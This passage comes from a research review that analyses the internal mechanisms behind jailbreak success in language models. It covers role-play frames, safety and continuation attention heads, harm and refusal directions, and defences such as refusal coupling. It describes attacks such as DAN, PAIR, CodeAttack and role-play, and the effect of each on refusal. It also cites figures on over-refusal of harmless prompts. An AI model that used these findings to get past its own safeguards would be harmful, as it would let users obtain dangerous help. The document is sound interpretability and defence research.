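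They also varied how much one model, GPT-oss-120b, reasoned before it answered. With 64,000 tokens of text, its average safety ratio for inferred requests was 12 percent at low effort, 40 percent at medium and 63 percent at high. The text was equally long each time, so even at low effort the prompt contained everything the model needed to recognise the harm. Distraction could still have contributed to the failures at low effort, because each reasoning step gives the model another chance to attend to fragments it missed. If so, the distraction was temporary and more reasoning could correct it.

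## Does context override the system prompt or the trained habit of refusing?

Context overrides a rule, whether the rule comes from the system prompt or from training, only if the rule still has some influence on the model when the model breaks it. Compliance alone doesn't show that context overrode a safety rule, because the model would also comply if the rule had no influence on its reply.

### Safety prompts with examples added

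Wang, Yang and colleagues compared two kinds of safety prompt. The role-based prompt describes the model as a safe and harmless assistant, and the task-based prompt makes safe answers the model's task. Both tell the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers placed three examples after the safety prompt and applied six known jailbreaks to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. A judge model rated the replies, and the safety rate is the share it rated safe.

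One set of examples contained ordinary questions with helpful answers, and the other contained harmful requests that the assistant refused. Neither set showed harmful behaviour, so the experiment tests whether harmless context can weaken a safety prompt, not whether harmful demonstrations can.

The table shows how many percentage points the examples added to the safety rate, or took from it.

| Model | Role prompt, ordinary answers | Role prompt, refusals | Task prompt, ordinary answers | Task prompt, refusals |
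|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Both main results come from Qwen-7B-Chat. Refusal examples raised its safety rate under the role prompt from 94.6 to 99.1 percent, and ordinary answers lowered it under the task prompt from 96.5 to 75.3 percent.

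Examples seem to do more damage to task prompts than to role prompts, but it is doubtful that they generally improve role prompts. Wang, Yang and colleagues report average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points for role prompts, but these averages leave out the reasoning model, while their average losses for task prompts include it. With all five models, the role prompt gains 0.1 points from examples of ordinary answers and loses 0.9 from examples of refusals. Across all the test sets, role prompts lose an average of 0.6 and 0.9 points and task prompts lose 3.0 and 4.0, with a lot of variation.

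Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the damage to attention distraction, but they derived this explanation from theory and left attention analysis to future work. They describe their explanations as hypotheses. The theory also does not easily explain why the two prompts differ. The role prompt has 22 words and the task prompt has 26, and both come before the examples, so dilution should weaken the role prompt at least as much as the task prompt. The researchers attribute the larger average loss from refusal examples to their greater length, but in the one pair of examples they print, the refusal example is shorter, at 22 words against 25.

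Prompt overriding can explain part of the same result without any loss of attention. Three ordinary questions with helpful answers show an assistant doing what it is asked, which could make the jailbreak more effective. With a role prompt, the same examples could instead reinforce the role of a safe assistant and help the model resist an attack that assigns it a different role.

The results with refusal examples are harder to explain by overriding. These examples should make the model more likely to refuse, but under the task prompt they lowered the safety rate in four of the five models. This also counts against a simple form of induction, in which examples of refusing teach the model to refuse. Distraction fits these four results better, although it doesn't explain why Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety rate fell 9.7 points when the examples were ordinary answers but did not fall when they were refusals.

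### Which instructions should win?

In 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the more privileged instruction takes priority when two conflict. A developer's system prompt outranks a user's message, so a user's role-play frame should not cancel a safety rule in the system prompt. If it does, the model has either not applied the ranking or not used the rule at all.

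Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy could explain their result, because an instruction about who the model is might have higher priority than one about what it should do. But an instruction's priority in the hierarchy depends on its source, and both safety prompts are system prompts, so the model would have to have learned separately to put identity above tasks.

Explicit safety rules had a large effect in these tests. Qwen3-8B gave safe replies to 75.6 percent of the attacks without a safety prompt, 93.1 percent with the task prompt and 98.8 percent with the role prompt. Most of the attacks that beat the model's trained default therefore failed once a short written rule was present. This suggests that the model could still recognize the requests as harmful, since it could hardly have applied the rule otherwise.

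### What a safety instruction changes inside the model

Usama and Chang looked at the internal effect of system prompts in *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026). They gave 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same 100 questions under 20 different system prompts, and compared the internal vectors with those from a run without a system prompt. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA):

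$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

$X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors for the same tokens in the two runs, after subtracting the average, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the vectors are arranged the same way in both runs, even if the whole arrangement is rotated or rescaled. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its CKA fell below 0.95.

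In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed an average of 50.3 percent of layers, and those that set an output format changed 44.5 percent. Safety prompts changed 7.3 percent, which was not significantly different from the 4.9 percent for near-empty prompts such as "You are an AI." The gap between persona and safety prompts was larger in LLaMA-3.1-70B, where persona prompts changed about 65 of the 80 layers and safety prompts changed about 7.

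The model had nevertheless encoded the safety prompts internally. In the 14 smaller models, a simple classifier could identify a system prompt's category, out of five, from the internal vectors. Its accuracy was at least 85 percent at every layer and averaged 97.8 percent, compared with 21 percent for guessing. Usama and Chang conclude that models process safety instructions without deeply acting on them, and that this explains why jailbreaks succeed so often.

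The second conclusion doesn't follow from these experiments. All the questions were harmless, so even a working rule against helping with crime should have left the answers unchanged, whereas a Shakespearean persona has to change nearly every sentence. We would need the same measurements on harmful requests to know whether safety instructions have a shallow effect when they matter. Usama and Chang also tested the causal role of the changed layers, but they used coding tasks and measured how much of the output was code.

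A prompt removing all restrictions affected the layers in almost the same pattern as prompts imposing them, with an average correlation of 0.997. This correlation compares how much each layer changed but not in which direction, so two instructions that pushed a model in opposite directions by the same amount could produce identical patterns.

The classifier result is more useful for assessing overriding. It shows that information about an instruction can persist through every layer while barely changing the overall arrangement, which would have to be the case if a rule were present but overridden. But the result comes from only 19 prompts, so the classifier may have relied on their wording rather than anything about safety. Also, none of the runs contained a jailbreak or a long context that could have displaced the rule.

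### Role-play with the request in plain view

Many jailbreaks work when the system prompt contains no safety rule, so they must be defeating the trained habit of refusing. Overriding a system prompt may involve a different mechanism, because in steering experiments by Wang, Miehling and colleagues, refusals ordered by a system prompt took more dimensions to control than refusals from safety training. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) studied how role-play defeats the trained habit while the harmful request stays fully visible.

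The experiments used four models from three families: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Each harmful request was paired with a benign one that had the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and both were put into four role-play frames. Depending on the model and test set, the models refused 41.0 to 99.4 percent of harmful requests without a frame and 0 to 10.4 percent with one, averaged over the four frames.

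Each frame had three optional parts. The persona assigned the model a role, the scenario presented the request as part of a situation, and the task part told the model what to write and which rules to follow. The table gives averages for three of the models. A judge counted an answer as harmful only if it gave concrete help, so the last column corresponds to the attack success rate.

| Parts included | Refusals | Harmful answers |
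|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Task | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and task | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and task | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

No single part reversed refusal by itself, and the persona, which most people would call role-play, had the smallest effect alone. Adding the task part to the scenario caused the largest increase in harmful answers, 46.5 percentage points, compared with only 12.5 when it was added without a scenario.

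Together, the three parts raise the odds of a harmful answer more than they would if their effects were independent. By itself, the persona multiplies the odds by about 1.33, the scenario by 1.48 and the task part by 2.22. If these effects were independent, all three together would multiply the odds by about 4.4 and produce harmful answers 41 percent of the time, but the actual figure is 80.2 percent. The calculation is rough because these are averages over different models and requests, but the gap is large.

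Harmful task induction can naturally explain why a role, a situation and a set of instructions stop refusals together but not alone. Together they make a coherent assignment, which none of them specifies alone. Overriding can also explain it, because the models always chose the most likely next token. Suppose the habit of refusing has a strength of 8, and the three parts counter it with strengths of 4, 5 and 6. Any one part would be too weak to change the output, but any two would add up to more than 8.

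One result favours induction. When the researchers added the scenario and task parts of one frame to benign requests for Llama-3.1-8B, the judge found harmful content in 31.4 percent of the answers and useful help in only 14.3 percent. The frame apparently led the model towards harmful material even when nobody had asked for any. A frame that only weakened refusal would not have this effect, because a benign request gives the model nothing to refuse.

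### Where the signal weakens

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how the difference between harmful and benign requests changes inside the model. Let $r$ be the average internal vector for harmful requests minus the average for benign ones, without role-play, and let $\delta$ be the same difference with role-play. They compute

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means that the difference keeps its full strength along its original direction under role-play, and a score of 0 means that it has no component left along that direction. For example, if $r$ is (2, 0) and $\delta$ is (0.2, 1), the score is 0.1.

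The score was measured at the request's tokens and again at the formatting tokens that introduce the reply. The table shows the range of scores in the late layers across three models.

| | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| At the request, refusal reversed | 0.75–0.80 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Before the reply, refusal reversed | 0.09–0.14 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Before the reply, refusal kept | 0.26–0.30 | 0.35–0.40 |

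When role-play succeeded, the model still distinguished harmful from benign requests while processing the request, but the distinction was much weaker at the point where the reply begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call this "safety-relay attenuation".

This pattern is consistent with overriding, since the model registered the harm and still complied, but distraction would also produce it. If too little information from the request reaches the late tokens, the harm signal will be strong at the request and weak before the reply.

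The measure can't distinguish between the two explanations because $r$, like the refusal direction, captures refusal as well as harm just before the reply. Once role-play makes the model answer both harmful and harmless requests, the refusal part of $r$ disappears under either explanation.

The scores at the request are high partly because the task part, like a suffix, comes after the request and so couldn't have affected them. They show only that the persona and the opening of the scenario leave the difference mostly intact. The score before the reply dropped by about 60 to 75 percent even when the model kept refusing, so a large drop doesn't by itself end refusal.

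For Llama and Qwen, the role-play prompts in this comparison omitted a system message that the plain prompts included. The message only described the model as a helpful assistant, so omitting it removed no safety rule. Gemma shows the same pattern with no system message in either condition, and the experiment with separate parts kept the system message constant.

### Reversing the effect of role-play

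To test whether these internal changes matter, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the vectors at the formatting tokens before the reply. They subtracted the average change the scenario had caused, with the task part present and no persona. On test requests, the rate of harmful answers fell by 71.7 percentage points in Gemma, 54.5 in Llama, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3.

The same edit raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. An edit that makes a model refuse almost everything would stop any jailbreak, so stopping this one provides little evidence about how it worked. The result does show that the state of a few tokens before the reply is enough to determine whether the model refuses.

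A more targeted experiment in Llama-3.1-8B replaced the outputs of individual components with outputs recorded from the same request without the scenario or without the task part. Replacing the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 removed the scenario's contribution there and lowered the rate of harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. For the task part, replacing the output of the MLP in layer 10 had the largest effect, a drop of 33.3 points. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen groups of heads had no comparable effect. Most of the 258 test requests had already appeared in earlier stages of the project, so this is more a confirmation than an independent test. But the 56.2-point drop would vanish only if the judge were wrong about at least 145 of the 516 answers.

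Copying the attention heads' outputs from runs with the scenario into runs without it raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points. The heads are therefore important for this jailbreak, but they can't produce most of its effect alone.

It remains unclear what these heads contribute. Their output includes information from both the scenario and the request, so replacing it could remove a signal that promotes compliance, restore information about harm, or both. Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the heads distinguish acting out a situation from analysing it. The results changed when they switched between the two, but also when they reworded the same instruction, so they could not identify a stable function.

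### Heads that favour refusing and heads that favour continuing

Deng and colleagues have the most direct evidence of competing influences inside the model. They studied a jailbreak that depends on the boundary between the user's turn and the model's reply. For the same request, the same text had much more effect on one side of this boundary than on the other. A shortage of attention caused by added length does not easily explain this difference, because both versions are the same length.

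They searched for the attention heads involved in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with path patching, which here means activation patching applied to one head at a time, and measured the effect on the next token. Their score is

$$\Delta = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{jailbreak}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they match. A high score should mean that patching the head moves the jailbroken model back towards refusal. The score has this meaning if the patch goes from the refusing run into the jailbreak run. The paper describes patching in the opposite direction, which would give the highest possible score to a head with no influence. This may be a mistake in the description, but it makes the selection of heads harder to trust without further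 tests.

The further tests do show that the selected heads matter. The table gives the attack success rate in Llama-2-7B-Chat after changing three heads of each kind. Amplifying a head means multiplying its output by 5.

| Test set | No change | Safety heads zeroed | Continuation heads zeroed | Random heads zeroed | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
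| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

Deng and colleagues sorted heads into the two kinds by what happened when they zeroed them, so the effects of zeroing partly follow from the definition. The amplification results are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee that strengthening a continuation head would raise the success rate on AdvBench fourfold.

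Zeroing the continuation heads prevented only about a quarter of the successful attacks. Either other components can also sustain the jailbreak, or the model's tendency to refuse may be too weak in the remaining cases even without these heads opposing it. Replies were limited to 32 tokens, so the judge saw how an answer began but not whether it would have become useful.

Deng and colleagues then used both kinds of head in a defence. At every step, it computes the model's scores for the next token once with the safety heads amplified and once with the continuation heads amplified, then adds a multiple of the difference to the normal scores. This lowered attack success on MaliciousInstruct from 58 to 10 percent in Llama and from 68 to 7 percent in Qwen. With randomly chosen heads, it fell only to 53 percent in Llama and 67 percent in Qwen. However, the defence also lowered Qwen's score on a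 test of following instructions from 72.5 to 61.6 percent.

The safety heads seem to function differently in Llama and Qwen. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether requests were harmful, so the correct response to a harmful request was to answer "yes" rather than refuse. Without its safety heads, Llama's recognition of harmful requests fell from 89.0 to 51.5 percent, while Qwen's stayed at 97.1 percent. When the researchers amplified the heads fivefold, Llama's recognition rose to 96.2 percent and Qwen's dropped to 44.6 percent, apparently because Qwen began refusing to answer the question.

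So Llama's safety heads help it recognise harm, while Qwen's mainly help it refuse. A jailbreak could weaken these heads in Qwen without affecting its recognition of harm, as overriding requires. In Llama, weakening them would also damage recognition, and the result would look more like distraction.

### Does refusal depend on the chat template?

The experiments on role-play and on prompt boundaries both point to the formatting tokens between the user's last word and the reply. Leong, Yin and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, cited in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026), that the safety mechanisms of aligned models tend to be anchored in this template region. If so, a jailbreak only has to change what happens at these few tokens, not how the model represents the request.

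The edits by Chowdhury and colleagues can't show that refusal depends especially on the template, because the model computes the first word of its reply from the last token of the prompt, and a large enough edit there can always change the reply. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence, because refusals dropped when they removed the formatting tokens and left the request unchanged.

Anchoring is compatible with both overriding and distraction. The template tokens have to draw information about the harm from the request, and they may also draw a signal to comply from the context. A jailbreak could weaken the information about harm, which would be distraction, or strengthen the signal to comply, which would be overriding. Anchoring helps explain why so little text can defeat training that otherwise works on nearly every plain request.

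### Can anyone measure the losing signal?

Saying that context overrides refusal may only restate that the model complied. Let $R$ be the strength of the model's tendency to refuse and $C$ the strength of its tendency to comply, so that it refuses when $R > C$. If we infer that $C$ was larger because the model complied, we still don't know why it was larger. $C$ would also be larger if distraction reduced $R$ almost to zero and left $C$ unchanged. Overriding can explain the compliance only if we measure $R$ during the jailbreak in a way that doesn't depend on whether the model refused.

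In the amplification experiment, multiplying the outputs of three safety heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat by 5 lowered attack success on AdvBench from 16.0 to 4.4 percent. Multiplication only scales what is already in a head's output, so it can restore refusal only if that output still contains something that favours refusing. In most of the successful attacks, the safety heads were therefore probably still favouring refusal but were outweighed.

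This doesn't show that the push towards refusal was as strong as it would have been without the jailbreak. Deng and colleagues did not report how much the safety heads' output changed between the two prompts. If it fell by half, distraction and overriding could each explain part of the effect. Amplifying a head might also make refusal more likely in general, whatever the model has detected in the request.

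Role-play does not seem to work by outweighing a full-strength refusal signal, which is what the strictest version of overriding would require. Just before the reply, the difference between harmful and benign requests had fallen to about a tenth to a quarter of its normal strength. A weaker version could still be right: the model registers the harm at the request, but the role-play stops it from turning that into a refusal. Testing this would require measuring harm and refusal separately at the same late tokens.

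Neither experiment used examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The idea that such examples override an active refusal signal in many-shot jailbreaks still needs to be measured directly.

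## Does the model still recognise the harm when it complies?

Attention distraction predicts that the harmfulness representation, the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, is weak at the end of the prompt. Prompt overriding predicts a strong harm signal but a weak refusal signal. Harmful task induction is compatible with a strong harm signal, and the model may even use it as a cue, since a model that has inferred the task "answer harmful requests" has to recognise a harmful request to know that the task applies.

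A strong harm signal during a jailbreak would be evidence against distraction, though either overriding or induction could still explain why the model complied. A weak signal would be evidence against overriding, but it wouldn't prove distraction, because a model could attend to every word of a request disguised as a programming exercise and still not recognise the harm.

### How researchers separate harm from refusal

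Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the reply.

At each position and layer, they averaged the vectors for refused harmful requests to get a centre $\mu_{RH}$, and the vectors for answered harmless requests to get a centre $\mu_{AH}$. They then scored the vector $h$ for each mistake:

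$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{RH}) - \cos(h, \mu_{AH})$$

If $h$ has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first centre and 0.5 with the second, the score is 0.3, so the model represents this request more like a refused harmful one. A harmful request that the model answers should score above zero where the model mainly represents harm, and below zero where it mainly represents its decision.

At the last token of the request, answered harmful requests mostly scored above zero in all three models, and refused harmless requests mostly scored below zero. At the last formatting token, both results reversed. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. The models therefore seem to represent harm most clearly at the end of the request, and refusal a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may not be the best cut-off. The test also used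 plain requests, so the scores alone don't show what happens in a jailbreak.

To test cause and effect, they computed a harmfulness direction in the same way as the refusal direction, but at the last token of the request. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so they couldn't distinguish the two by refusals alone. They therefore followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm (the correct answer was "no"). The models tended to answer "yes" with the harmfulness direction added, but "no" with the refusal direction added.

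The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes a model's assessment of harm, because a vector that only caused refusals wouldn't produce a "yes". The second result is less informative. The model might answer "no" because it still judges the request harmless, or because the refusal direction makes negative replies more likely in general.

Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions stopped it from refusing but barely changed its harm signal. Some jailbreaks similarly reduced the refusal signal without suppressing the harm signal.

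### Three attacks and three patterns

*HARC* reports how three attacks affect each signal. DAN gives the model a persona with no restrictions. PAIR uses a second model to reword the request until the target model complies. CodeAttack turns the request into a code-completion task. The harmfulness and refusal directions came from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at the same two positions Zhao and colleagues used. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and much less alike in the late layers, so the main comparison uses layer 27.

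| Attack on Llama-3.1-8B | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed, below the level of harmless prompts | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | About the level of harmless prompts | About the level of harmless prompts | Weaker, but distinct from harmless replies |

Overriding predicts the DAN pattern, but distraction could also produce it, because the researchers measured the harm signal several tokens before the refusal signal. The same applies to the role-play study in the previous section.

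Distraction predicts the CodeAttack pattern, but disguise explains it at least as plausibly. The attack changes the form of the request, so the model may never compute a strong harm signal, rather than compute one and then lose it.

PAIR doesn't fit any of the explanations well, because the model complies even though the refusal signal stays active. This result also contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

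The three patterns are less distinct in Qwen-2.5-7B. CodeAttack again looked like a harmless prompt, but DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high values for harm and for refusal. The clean division into three mechanisms therefore depends partly on which model is tested.

The harmfulness direction could also reflect some differences in style. The harmful prompts came from a list of harmful instructions and the harmless ones from a collection of ordinary conversations, so the two sets probably differ in style as well as in harm. An attack that rewords a request in an educational tone, as PAIR often does, might then lower the measured harm signal partly by changing the style.

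### Do probes of harm measure refusal?

PAIR had a different effect on the harm signal in an earlier study. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless rewrites of the same prompts. From about the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B onwards, the probes were nearly 99 percent accurate. They then applied the probes to seven kinds of successful jailbreak.

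The probes classified most of the jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. They classified DeepInception, which embeds a request in a story within a story, as safe in every layer, along with two attacks that reword requests or recast them as code. They classified PAIR as harmful again by the final layers, but *HARC* reports a suppressed harm signal for PAIR in nearly all layers.

The two findings may be compatible, because He and colleagues applied their probes at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. When He and colleagues translated the probes' directions into words, two of the three kinds of probe gave "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other, which relate to answering and refusing rather than to safety and harm. If the probes mostly track refusal, then both studies found that PAIR leaves the refusal signal active.

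On the same reading, the DeepInception result would show only that the refusal signal was gone by the end of the prompt. The model might still have recognised the harm, and we would need a measurement at the end of the request to find out.

A model with an active refusal signal can still comply later in its response. He et al. point out that a model may begin with a refusal and then produce harmful content. Measurements at the end of the prompt would miss that change.

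### Harm signals during the reply

The experiments in *HARC* therefore continue into the reply. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of replies of three kinds and subtracted the averages:

$$v_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{benign}}$ is the average for ordinary answers, $\bar h_{\text{refusal}}$ the average for refusals, and $\bar h_{\text{harmful}}$ the average for harmful answers, obtained by ablating the refusal direction in the prompt. The second subtraction compares two replies to the same kind of request, so the subject of the request mostly cancels out.

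During successful DAN and PAIR attacks, both signals rose to about the same level as when the model replies to plain harmful requests. They rose less for CodeAttack. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, but too late to stop complying.

This is weaker evidence for early recognition than it may seem. A successful jailbreak produces harmful text by definition, and each new token can draw on the text before it. The signal may therefore not have "returned", because the model may be detecting harm for the first time in its own answer. The comparison also takes each attack's signal at its peak in the reply, which favours high values. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the two reply directions are too similar to provide much separate information, with a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama.

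Still, the result is hard to explain by distraction alone. If the model complied only because it had missed the harm, we would expect it to stop once it detected the harm. It continued, so something else must have caused it to keep complying. The most obvious candidate is the opening of the reply, since later tokens build on it.

### What happens when training ties refusal to harm?

If a jailbreak leaves the harm signal intact, making refusal depend on that signal should stop the jailbreak. Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC) applies this idea by training the model until harmful prompts activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions and harmless prompts activate neither. The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on the same data. The first four rows are attack success rates, and the last is the refusal rate on harmless prompts that models tend to mistake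 for harmful ones.

| | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

The coupling helped least against CodeAttack, which had the weakest harm signal. We would expect this if refusal now depended on that signal. But ordinary fine-tuning without the coupling stopped PAIR and persuasive rewrites about as well, so their lower success rates with coupling are weak evidence about how those attacks work.

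The last row is more informative. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model refuse more than twice as many harmless prompts as before, while coupling cut these refusals to about a third of the original number. Tying refusal to the harm signal apparently made refusals more accurate, which suggests that the original model had information about harm that it did not fully use.

### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that keep signalling

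Yin and colleagues used their pairs of refused requests and successful attacks to find which attention heads lose their refusal signal under attack and which keep it. They took the refusal direction from a middle layer and traced it backwards through the model's weights, which gave each head $i$ its own vector $r_i$. The head's score is $o_i \cdot r_i$, where $o_i$ is its output at the end of the prompt. A high score means the head contributes to refusal.

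They then compared the distribution of scores for different prompts using the overlap coefficient:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min(p_1(x), p_2(x))\,dx$$

The overlap is 1 if the distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$ are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. Yin and colleagues first selected heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmless prompts and refused harmful prompts. Among these, they looked for heads with an overlap below 0.5 between the refused harmful prompts and the successful attacks.

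| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads analysed | 416 | 480 |
| Score about the same under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Score lower under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Score higher under attack | 17 | 19 |

Most of the heads that respond to harmful prompts therefore kept or increased their contribution to refusal. The heads with lower scores were mostly in layers 0 to 3, and those with higher scores were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

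To test whether the suppressed heads matter, Yin and colleagues gave the models plain harmful requests and imitated an attack by subtracting $0.8\,r_i$ from the output of selected heads at the end of the prompt. Editing only eight heads raised the attack success rate from 0 to about 95 percent in Llama-3-8B, and to 81.6 percent in Llama-2-7B. Editing all the suppressed heads raised it to 99.5 and 83.7 percent. The same edit to equal numbers of random heads gave only 4.0 and 10.2 percent.

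The edit that Yin and colleagues call ablation adds a push against refusal rather than removing a head, and the push is larger in heads with a longer $r_i$. The random heads may have received a weaker push, which could account for part of the difference. The experiment shows that a push against refusal in a few early heads is enough to make these models comply. Yin and colleagues say that real attacks may also work in other ways.

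They made the same edit to the strengthened heads during successful attacks. The average size of the refusal activations in the middle layers fell by 18 percent in Llama-2 and 14 percent in Llama-3, so these heads supply part of the refusal signal that remains during an attack. But the attacks had already reduced this average by 44 percent in Llama-2 and 28 percent in Llama-3, compared with plain harmful requests. The measure also ignores the sign of each activation, so a head that suppresses refusal counts as much as one that promotes it.

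The most useful result for comparing the explanations is that the heads' scores departed from the average for harmless prompts mainly through the tokens that the attack had added, rather than those of the request. Yin and colleagues divided each head's score between the two sets of tokens and measured both parts in standard deviations from that average. The request's tokens had median contributions between −0.15 and 0.15 in both groups of heads, while the added tokens contributed about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and about +1.5 in the strengthened ones.

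Distraction can explain why the request contributes so little, but it can't easily explain the −1.5. If the added text only drew attention away from the harm, a head's score should fall towards the level for harmless prompts, not well below it. The added text apparently makes these heads work against refusal, which is closer to overriding.

The +1.5 makes it doubtful that the strengthened heads still recognise the harmful request. Their signal comes mostly from the attack text, so they may be responding to signs of a jailbreak. Yin and colleagues call the surviving signal "robust harmful features", but they measured it along the refusal direction, so it could be a push towards refusal that has little to do with the request.

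A model's activations can still show that a prompt is harmful when the model doesn't refuse it. Yin and colleagues built a detector, without further training, by combining the activations that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. On SALAD-Bench, a test set with attacked prompts, the detector scored 0.976 at identifying harmful prompts given to Gemma-2B, where 1 is perfect, while the model's own refusals scored 0.270. This doesn't show whether the model uses the same information to produce its reply.

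Yin and colleagues acknowledge several further limits. They left out the MLP layers, used a single refusal direction, and mainly studied two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Successful attacks were rare, so the samples are small. The main results also combine four kinds of attack, including many-shot prompts, optimised suffixes and PAIR, so these averages would not show whether many-shot prompts have a different effect from the others.

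### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* argues that many types of jailbreak share a mechanism. If they do, evidence about suffixes or reworded requests could also apply to demonstrations and role-play. The experiments covered 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven chat models. For each type that worked well, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's internal vectors for the jailbreak and for the plain request, and called the result a jailbreak vector.

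The vectors for different jailbreak types were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. The researchers then subtracted one type's vector while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. They tested each vector on jailbreaks of its own type and of other types. The table shows the average share that still succeeded in five of the models. For the third column, the researchers first removed each vector's component along a harmfulness direction.

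| Model | Jailbreak vector | Harm part removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

Subtracting a random vector of the same size also stopped between a fifth and two fifths of the jailbreaks, probably because it disrupts the model generally. Subtracting the jailbreak vectors stopped many more, and adding them to plain harmful requests made models comply. Using the jailbreak vectors also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points.

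The third column suggests that suppressing the harm signal is an important part of what the jailbreaks share, except in MPT 7B, where removing the harm part from the vectors made almost no difference. The jailbreaks must also share something else, because the vectors without the harm part still worked better than random ones in all five models. Jailbreaks that suppressed the harm signal more were also not consistently more successful. Asking for a poem or surrounding the request with distracting tasks lowered the signal most, but these were not the most effective jailbreaks.

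However, the researchers may have measured refusal as well as harm. They read the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. To check it, they showed that it makes models refuse harmless questions, but a refusal direction would also do that. When they repeated part of the analysis with an average over all the tokens in the prompt, the harm signal dropped less in every model except MPT.

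Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. When the test included the same kinds of attack as the training data, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time in three models and at least 70 percent in two.

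For each of the ten most successful attacks, Kirch and colleagues then trained the probes without that attack and tested them on it. Average accuracy ranged from 41 to 64 percent in four of the models and from 74 to 79 percent in the fifth, Ministral 8B. Guessing would give 50 percent. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, although they don't rule out universal features that their probes could not detect.

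### Can both findings be true?

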